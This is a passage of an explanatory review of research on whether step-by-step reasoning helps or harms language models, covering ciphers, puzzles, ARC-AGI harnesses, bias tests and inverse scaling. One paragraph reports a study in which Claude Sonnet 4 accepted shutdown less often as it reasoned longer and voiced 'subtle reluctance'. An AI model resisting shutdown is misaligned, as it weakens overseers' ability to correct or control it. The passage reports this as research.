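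Rescues were also more common at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model could recall an answer directly from the coded word, without the steps, and that it weighed this answer against the steps. If so, a trace can show genuine work on the problem and still be only one of the things that determined the answer.

The written letters did matter, though. When GPT-4 went through the same steps but wrote an asterisk for each letter, accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answering, even with instructions to work out each letter silently. The quality of the worked example in the prompt mattered far less. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random letters, or when it showed a shift of 14 labeled as 13. The example apparently supplied the format, and the rest came from what GPT-4 had already learned about shift ciphers. It would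 have no such learning to draw on for a truly new cipher.

### Reasoning training shrinks the effect

The cipher test grew out of a prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models trained to predict text would be sensitive to the probability of their answers, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, and to a lesser degree to the probability of their inputs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on an earlier version of the test, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

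OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model with extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, so it was a natural model for testing whether such training stops accuracy from depending on how probable the answer is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 four tasks whose answers varied in probability: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's in percentage points.

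O1 had much less trouble than earlier models with rare versions of tasks. Earlier models had done much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two versions. On five such pairs of common and rare tasks, it did about equally well on both. The tasks might just have been too easy to reveal a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the cipher task had less likely answer words, o1 was better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12, although 12 takes slightly less work. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was almost the same. O1 may have made up for unfamiliarity with extra reasoning.

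OpenAI showed users the length of o1's traces but not their content, so McCoy and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison of steps and answers. They suggest that the model could favor likely text when it writes its steps or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning. Because o1 and GPT-4 differ in much besides reasoning, the improvement can't all be attributed to the written steps.

Models' bias toward likely text may have weakened further since then, at least for simple operations. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b reliably copied long numbers that are effectively random, so nothing in the training data makes one more likely than another. But the experiment didn't vary how likely the answer was, so we can't conclude from it that the bias is gone.

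### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, which models may have seen in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned these problems into templates, so that a program could generate many versions with other names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. Someone who understood the original problem should be able to solve the new one, so the drop suggests that familiarity with the published questions accounted for part of the original scores. Some of the drop could also come from the arithmetic, if the new numbers are harder to work with.

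Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when *GSM-Symbolic* added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In the pen problem, the clause might be that five of Maria's pens are slightly shorter than the others. The answer is still 39, but a model that subtracts every number describing a smaller or missing quantity gets 34. The models wrote out their steps, but this did not prevent the error, because the steps included the unnecessary subtraction. *GSM-Symbolic* did not compare these results with direct answers, so it doesn't show whether writing steps made the models more or less vulnerable to such clauses.

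These scores do not establish a limit on current models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI lists a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem about networks, among the achievements of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had found a proof before, so the training data could not have contained one. This rules out the conclusion that language models can only match patterns from known solutions. The model may still fail to ignore a stray clause in a school problem, because that takes judgement about relevance more than mathematical skill.

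### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and make it longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* did this with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They also compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace.

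On the easiest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better, with fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a growing advantage. On the largest, both versions scored zero, although the collapse came later with thinking. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve, which might suggest that they gave up, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that this is an interpretation of their token counts.

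Adding a few disks can make accuracy collapse even if a model's understanding of the puzzle doesn't change, so many readers were hasty to conclude from the collapse that the models do not really reason. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake would solve 77 per cent of 8-disk towers, 36 per cent of 10-disk towers and 2 per cent of 12-disk towers.

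Critics also found two faults in the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that models ran into output-length limits on the largest towers. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at five tokens per move the list would fill more than 160,000 tokens. The other fault was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without certain combinations being left together, which is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The test still counted the models' failure to find a solution as an error.

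The objection that some river crossings were unsolvable fully accounts for the failures on those puzzles. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable crossings, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. Even at five tokens per move, a 10-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens, and models were already failing at around 8 disks. The same paper also had models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, which removes the need for one long answer, and they still struggled at about that size.

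*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reports a preliminary test in which Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the procedure, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the standard program appears in many programming textbooks. The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, whereas rearranging stacks of blocks may take few moves but offers many choices at each one. A model can therefore make over 100 correct moves on one puzzle and fail on another with a much shorter solution.

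The original finding still supports a narrower claim, that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures they could describe. Newer models can go further when they are given the plan. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5's run of additions was slightly longer than the 2,047 moves of an 11-disk tower, although an addition and a legal move are different operations. Models reach their limit much sooner when they also have to find the moves themselves, as even Claude Opus 4.5 did in Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzles.

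### Puzzles made to be new

Altered problems still resemble known ones, so the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes tests made of tasks that are meant to be new to everyone who takes them. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it.

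ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. In a paper in May, François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3 per cent. By December, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6 per cent. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, a model gets a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to discover these by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, but 50 per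 cent doesn't mean that the model finished half of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in November.

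All of these figures come from the standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With a different harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. ARC Prize's list of results puts both kinds of score in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, with GPT-5.6's from the standard harness and newer models' from the other, so the column exaggerates the progress between them.

These rapid gains make it hard to maintain that large models fail whenever a problem lies outside their training data, but it is less clear how new the tasks still were. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private but publishes others, and by November developers had had eight months to prepare their models for games of this kind. Doing well on one new format also didn't guarantee doing well on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78 per cent on the games.

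### How much of the gain comes from written steps

Part of that gap came from the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned before each move, but the standard harness then discarded the reasoning. OpenAI ran the model again with settings that kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised old material, instead of cutting it off, when the conversation became too long. The score tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Pai and Xian also saw success collapse when they removed a model's earlier reasoning between calls.

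This is probably strong evidence for explicit reasoning in GPT-5.6, although the two settings changed together. The results for its successor make the broader case less clear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

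| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, provider adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

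With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent, only 3.2 points below its best result. Changing the harness at that setting added 61.5 points, while raising effort from none to max in the standard harness added 27.5. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve when effort is set to none, so most of the adapter's benefit there presumably comes from giving the model a fuller record of what it had already seen and done.

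Effort did matter in the standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at max. More thinking before each move may partly make up for a poor memory of earlier moves. However, the no-effort setting scored far higher than low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model wrote notes in the standard harness, so it wasn't answering directly. The notes that ARC Prize quotes are compact records of the game's state, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Nadgir and colleagues found that such records were what made written steps useful in solving equations. The run without reasoning effort also cost the most in both harnesses, so the model can't have been doing less work overall. It probably made more moves, and each move adds an observation that can partly replace a written step. These results therefore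 show that a high score doesn't depend on a long hidden trace before each move, but they can't show how the model would do without any written intermediate text.

Other harnesses change what the model does as well as what it remembers. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness and the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 per cent to 95.35 per cent. Some of the rise came from a second attempt, with more reasoning, at games that had gone badly, because Zeng and colleagues kept the better score. But much of the work had also moved from the reasoning trace into code, which carries out every step exactly.

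Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Astra is slightly ahead on ARC Prize's list. Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5 to 49.8 per cent without its adapter.

The rise on ARC-AGI-2 is similarly hard to attribute, though harnesses are a smaller part of the problem. O3 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both reasoning models, so the 93 points between them can't be used to measure the difference between reasoning and answering directly. They also differ in their training data, in how much OpenAI trained them, and probably in size. Written reasoning in ordinary language may not be necessary for a respectable score. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 had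 scored about the same with thinking a year earlier, although on a different set of puzzles. A model with so few parameters is unlikely to have reached that score by reasoning in English.

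## Longer reasoning and misleading cues

Writing out steps can help a model override a heuristic, because working through a problem may show that the heuristic's answer is wrong. It can also lead the model to justify that answer, or to use a cue it would have ignored if it had answered directly. Both effects seem to occur, depending on the cue and on how long the model reasons.

### Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer

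The case for using step-by-step reasoning to override a first answer is clearest on questions like this one. A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. GPT-3, an early language model, often answered 10. A model that writes out the sum has the mismatch between 120 and 110 in its input before it gives its final answer.

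Psychologists call a set of such questions the Cognitive Reflection Test, and people do badly on it too. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) uses 150 newer questions of the same kind, on which people gave the tempting wrong answer 55 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. Jev, an AI system, picked the right answer on 99 per cent of them, although it chose from four listed options, which is easier than answering freely. Each question also has a control version in which the tempting answer is right, to catch a system that has only learned to distrust obvious answers.

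A high score doesn't prove that reasoning overrode an intuitive wrong answer. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that the original questions are so widely known that high scores increasingly reflect earlier exposure. This is a bigger problem with language models, which may have read the bat-and-ball answer many times in training. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off helps, because its earlier exposure is the same in both conditions. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison as a preliminary check and found that more reasoning improved performance on a standard test of deliberate thinking.

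### Biases with reasoning on and off

In the bat-and-ball problem, a model can check its answer by adding the two prices. Many everyday judgements can't be checked this way, and the benefit of reasoning is much harder to find for them.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six biases known from psychology. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Another is framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. Each of 30 management scenarios came in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model picked an option on a numbered scale. The bias score is

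s = k · (mean choice in the biased version − mean choice in the neutral version) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

In a test of seven models from four families, the reasoning models showed slightly larger bias shifts than their non-reasoning counterparts in every family, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be chance. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. Its average score of 0.163 amounts to a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale, and further reasoning did not reduce it. Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but by less than a tenth.

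The framing effect and loss aversion were both reversed, with average scores of −0.336 and −0.586, although the loss aversion scores varied widely across the five scenarios. Kraishan points out that a model that maximised expected value would produce this reversal of loss aversion. If the models were doing this, the score counts some sound choices as bias, which makes the overall comparison less informative than the one for anchoring.

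The models also reasoned very little. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every budget above zero and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used between about 1,300 and 1,600 tokens regardless of the limit. With only five scenarios per bias and such a narrow range of reasoning lengths, the study can't rule out that much longer reasoning would help.

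Halimeh and colleagues ran a larger experiment that also compared different kinds of cue. They tested 3,600 shopping agents, which are language models that operate a website as a person would, in a simulated grocery store. The agents used six recent models, with reasoning either off or high, and chose one product in each of six categories. In some stores one product was already selected, and in others a label said that other shoppers preferred it. Each product was favoured in this way for half of the agents, so if the nudges had no effect, agents would choose the favoured product about 50 per cent of the time.

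Reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept the preselected product from 92 to 86 per cent, but raised the share that followed other shoppers from 96 to 98 per cent. These effects varied widely between models. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 per cent of the time instead of 84, which is no better than chance, so the nudge no longer had an effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed other shoppers 99 per cent of the time with reasoning, up from 91 per cent without it.

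A preselected box gives a shopper no reason to want the product, but popularity is at least weak evidence that it is good. Reasoning apparently made the models discount preselection and rely more on popularity. That is often sensible, but it leaves the models exposed to shops that invent popularity labels.

Reasoning can also raise a model's success rate without reducing its confirmation bias. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), three Qwen3 models had to find a hidden rule by testing guesses. They found it more often with thinking on, but their tests were no more likely to expose a wrong guess.

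### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to build tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They used two set-ups. In controlled overthinking, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using words such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and a token budget. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In natural overthinking, the prompt didn't mention length. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank across all the questions.

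The simplest task gives a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors separate the sentence from the question, and these are either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code. With numerical distractors, all models were almost perfect when they did little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent with five distractors, but only in the natural set-up. With code distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning in the controlled set-up.

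In the traces, models typically considered the distractors, then the simple answer, and then the distractors again. They tried to use everything in the prompt. This is a good habit on normal exam questions, where every number usually matters, but it is harmful when the prompt contains distractors.

Familiar wording caused a different error. In the Birthday Paradox, a group of only 23 people has a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday. A false version describes a room of n people with that same chance, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often began by noting the resemblance and then applied the mathematics of the real problem. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with more reasoning. Adding distractors to these questions made models more accurate, o3 most of all, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

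In the grades task, which uses real data, the model predicts a student's grade between 0 and 10 from hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. With longer reasoning, they depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Sleep and stress are only weakly related to grades in these data, though it is easy to explain plausibly why a tired, stressed student would get poor marks. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the predictions kept following study hours however long the model reasoned. In the traces, models look for the most similar students among the examples and start from their grades.

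The last main task is the zebra puzzle, a logic puzzle whose clues determine, for instance, who lives in each house and what job they have. Gema and colleagues estimate that even the largest grids need only about 6,400 tokens, well within the limit of 16,000. In the natural set-up, models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, but in the longest they often tried every possible arrangement and questioned sound deductions.

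The table shows the overall trends for three of the nine models as reasoning grew longer. "Noisy" means performance changed noticeably but the margins of error overlapped.

| Task | Set-up | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numbers as distractors | Controlled | Worse | Flat | Flat |
| Counting, numbers as distractors | Natural | Worse | Flat | Worse |
| Counting, code as distractors | Controlled | Worse | Better | Flat |
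| Counting, code as distractors | Natural | Worse | Flat | Noisy |
| Grades, no examples | Controlled | Worse | Noisy | Worse |
| Grades, no examples | Natural | Noisy | Flat | Noisy |
| Grades, with examples | Controlled | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Grades, with examples | Natural | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Zebra puzzles | Controlled | Better | Noisy | Noisy |
| Zebra puzzles | Natural | Worse | Worse | Worse |

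Eighteen of the 30 entries are flat or noisy, even though the researchers designed or chose the tasks to reveal a decline. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. The results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The models date from 2025, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

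Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety. They singled out one, on how the model feels about being switched off, because its trend was clear. Most of the others were flat or noisy. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3, and stayed at about 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about it. With a large reasoning budget, it described a "subtle reluctance", though it often questioned whether this was real or simulated. The short denial may be a stock phrase from training, and nobody knows which answer describes the model better.

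### Other people's beliefs, everyday traps and single letters

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind using Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench, the last of which covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. On Hi-ToM, o3's score fell from 83.8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 per cent at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

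The Qwen3 models allow a comparison with the same weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Thinking | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which Gong and colleagues interpret as a collapse of slow thinking. But they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, or about 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four to five characters per token. The limit may have cut off many of these responses before the model answered. Truncation would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6 per cent when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It could have contributed to o3's decline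 too, if the limit applied there.

Some models also seem to have relied on the answer options. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking improved markedly. In their traces, the models had been looking for the best-fitting option instead of working out who believed what. Hi-ToM is an awkward test of this because Zhong and colleagues found a shortcut in it, and a model that reasons less might do better by taking it.

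Longer reasoning has a milder effect on everyday questions with misleading cues. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in which an obvious cue suggests the wrong answer. For example, a user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the user has to drive the car there to return it. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7 to 74.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3 per cent.

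Tang emphasises that thinking helped with some traps and hurt with others. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about simple physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33.3 on questions about social intentions. But Tang gives a total of 300 responses per model, or 15 for each of the 20 kinds of trap, so a loss of 26.7 points is a difference of only four answers. With 20 categories, a few swings of that size could be due to chance. The small overall gain is also uncertain, since it is about ten answers in 300.

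The drop on palindromes in *SyntaxBench* is statistically stronger evidence of harm, but Qwen3.6-27B showed it only when the prompt contained solved examples. Without examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 per cent. With one example, thinking lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 81.9 per cent, and with four, from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent. In the four-example test, every additional error was a rejection of a real palindrome. Turning thinking on also changes the prompt's format, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the drop.

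On simple questions without traps, Aggarwal and colleagues found only limited evidence that overthinking significantly harms the Qwen3 hybrid models. One such question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The five Qwen3 models used an average of 1,373 to 1,632 tokens on these questions, and all five were slightly more accurate with thinking than without. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 95.9 to 98.1 per cent. Asking models not to overthink cut their tokens by 23 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

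That result is reassuring about ordinary questions, but it doesn't contradict Gema and colleagues. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a general question only if another model answered it correctly in all eight attempts, which would remove most questions with a misleading cue.

### Why longer traces go with wrong answers

The link between long traces and errors has at least three possible explanations. Harder questions may lead to longer traces, the additional steps may introduce mistakes, or a longer trace may give the model more opportunity to use irrelevant cues from the prompt. If difficulty is the whole explanation, cutting traces short will not improve the answers.

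Difficulty certainly plays a part in the link between longer reasoning and errors. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning and non-reasoning models both write more on harder problems, which confounds any comparison across different questions. The link also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that accuracy fell with length in DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all in Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

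Comparing several answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), shorter traces were still more accurate in such a comparison. The natural set-up of Gema and colleagues also compares answers to the same question. But even on the same question, a model that makes an early mistake may write more because the clues no longer fit together, in which case the error causes the extra length.

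The zebra puzzles suggest that this happens. All three models in the table did worse on their longest natural traces, but when the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 improved and the other two showed no clear trend. DeepSeek R1's large drop on the counting task also disappeared in the controlled set-up. Claude Opus 4's decline on that task appeared in both set-ups, which is much better evidence that the longer reasoning caused it. Even then, a word like "ultrathink" in the prompt may suggest to the model that the question has a catch.

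Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared long and short traces that follow the same plan. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models and used another language model to pair traces with matching plans, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 before pairing and about zero after. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace was only half a point less accurate on competition-style mathematics. In the few models where longer traces helped, the useful extra text was checking rather than elaboration.

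Wordiness alone therefore seems harmless. But this design excludes the failure that Gema and colleagues describe, because a trace that switches from a good plan to a distractor no longer matches the shorter trace it was paired with. Ordinary mathematics questions also contain few distractors.

Researchers can test whether additional steps introduce mistakes by interrupting a trace at each point and asking for the answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every line, mainly with models that answer questions about images. They call it harmful overthinking when a model can give the right answer at some point in its trace but ends with a wrong one. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, VL-Rethinker scored 70.5 per cent when it had to answer at once, 73.0 with its normal trace, and 84.9 if the researchers stopped it at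 the first right answer. Most of the later errors were faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and few were slips in calculation.

The 84.9 per cent figure overstates what better stopping could achieve, because stopping at the right moment every time would require already knowing the answer. It also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently among four options at five points would be right at least once 76 per cent of the time. Luck can't explain all of the harmful overthinking, though, because Caldarella and colleagues found more of it with free-form answers (24 per cent) than with multiple choice (11 per cent). Answering after the full trace was still more accurate than answering immediately, so reasoning corrected more answers than it made wrong.

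*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives a fairer count by including answers that changed in either direction. It made models reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened sooner on easier problems. Part of the harm may come from the method, since a trace that keeps restarting after a finished answer is unusual for the model. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* gives more direct evidence that earlier mistakes do damage. It reports that deleting failed attempts from a trace substantially raised accuracy, so models are apparently still influenced by ideas they have already rejected.

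Testing whether long traces bring in irrelevant cues requires changing the cue while keeping the question the same. In the counting task, more distractors led to longer traces and lower accuracy, although counting two fruits never became harder. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise found that each irrelevant answer option added about 42 tokens of thinking. These results show that cues lengthen traces, but not whether the cue or the added length lowers accuracy.

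The grades task better distinguishes random mistakes from misleading cues, because the researchers could see what the predictions depended on. With longer traces, the predictions became more closely tied to sleep and stress, which suggests that misleading cues influenced them. Random mistakes would have weakened the predictions' connection to every student habit.

The shopping experiment supports the same conclusion. High reasoning raised the share of choices that went to popular products from 96 to 98 per cent. Added errors alone can't explain this rise, because they would have moved choices towards 50 per cent under both nudges. Errors could explain the fall from 92 to 86 per cent for preselected products. The experiment compared high reasoning only with none, so it doesn't show whether an agent that already reasons would rely even more on popularity if it reasoned for longer.

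## Learning hidden rules from examples

When a prompt says that a message was encoded by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet, a model only has to apply that rule to decode it. If the prompt instead shows a few coded words with their solutions, the model has to infer the rule first. Learning a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

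Written steps often help a model apply a rule, but it is less clear that they help it infer one, because a model can produce the right output without stating the rule. People can similarly judge whether strings fit an artificial grammar that they can't explain. Suppose the prompt shows that the list [3, 0, 8] becomes [8] and asks what [9, 0, 5] becomes. At least three rules fit the example: keep the largest number, keep the last number, or keep whatever follows the zero. Suppose a model assigns these rules probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. If it writes down the most likely rule and applies it, it answers [9], which has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The other two rules both give [5], so a model that added up the probabilities for each answer would choose [5], which has a 60 per cent chance.

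Putting a rule into words can therefore discard information, because the sentence leaves out the alternatives and how plausible they were. This is only a possible mechanism, since models may not weigh rules this way when they answer directly, and a careful reasoning trace could include all three rules.

### Nine sets of puzzles

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) provided an early sign that explicit reasoning might not help with such tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve GPT-4's scores on abstract pattern puzzles, and on one multiple-choice set it lowered the scores of all three models tested.

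Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, ran a much larger test, with 16 models and 8,594 questions from nine benchmarks. Each question showed 2 to 14 inputs with their outputs and asked for the output of a new input. Some used coloured grids or rows of symbols, some used lists of numbers, and others paired sentences or commands with translations into an artificial language. The researchers used two prompts, one requesting only the answer and the other requesting reasoning first. Both included the same examples, which contained no reasoning.

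Direct answering was more accurate than step-by-step reasoning by an average of 5.10 percentage points (about 30 per cent against 25), a relative difference of 20.42 per cent. More elaborate reasoning prompts did even worse. One that had the model imagine three experts discussing the problem scored 9.64 points below direct answering.

The relative gap was largest on the grids and symbols, at 41.88 per cent, compared with 10.42 per cent on the language tasks. On MiniARC, a set of small grid puzzles, reasoning lowered the average score from 17.1 to 10.4 per cent, and every model lost accuracy. Sprague and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest gains from chain of thought on symbolic tasks, but their questions generally state the operation, such as sorting a list of words, whereas the grid puzzles require the model to infer it.

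On the two benchmarks that allow any number of examples, the gap between direct answering and step-by-step reasoning widened as Zheng and colleagues increased the number of examples from 3 to 15. More examples should make a rule easier to state, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why the reasoning went wrong. The widening gap fits the idea that direct answering uses details of the examples that a stated rule leaves out.

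Zheng and colleagues consider most of these benchmarks relatively out-of-distribution for the models. But they did not compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task, so their results cannot show how much unfamiliarity contributed to the gap.

### Distance from the examples and wrong rules

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a reasoning trace puts text between the examples and the answer, which may weaken the model's ability to continue the pattern. Second, models are bad at stating the rule.

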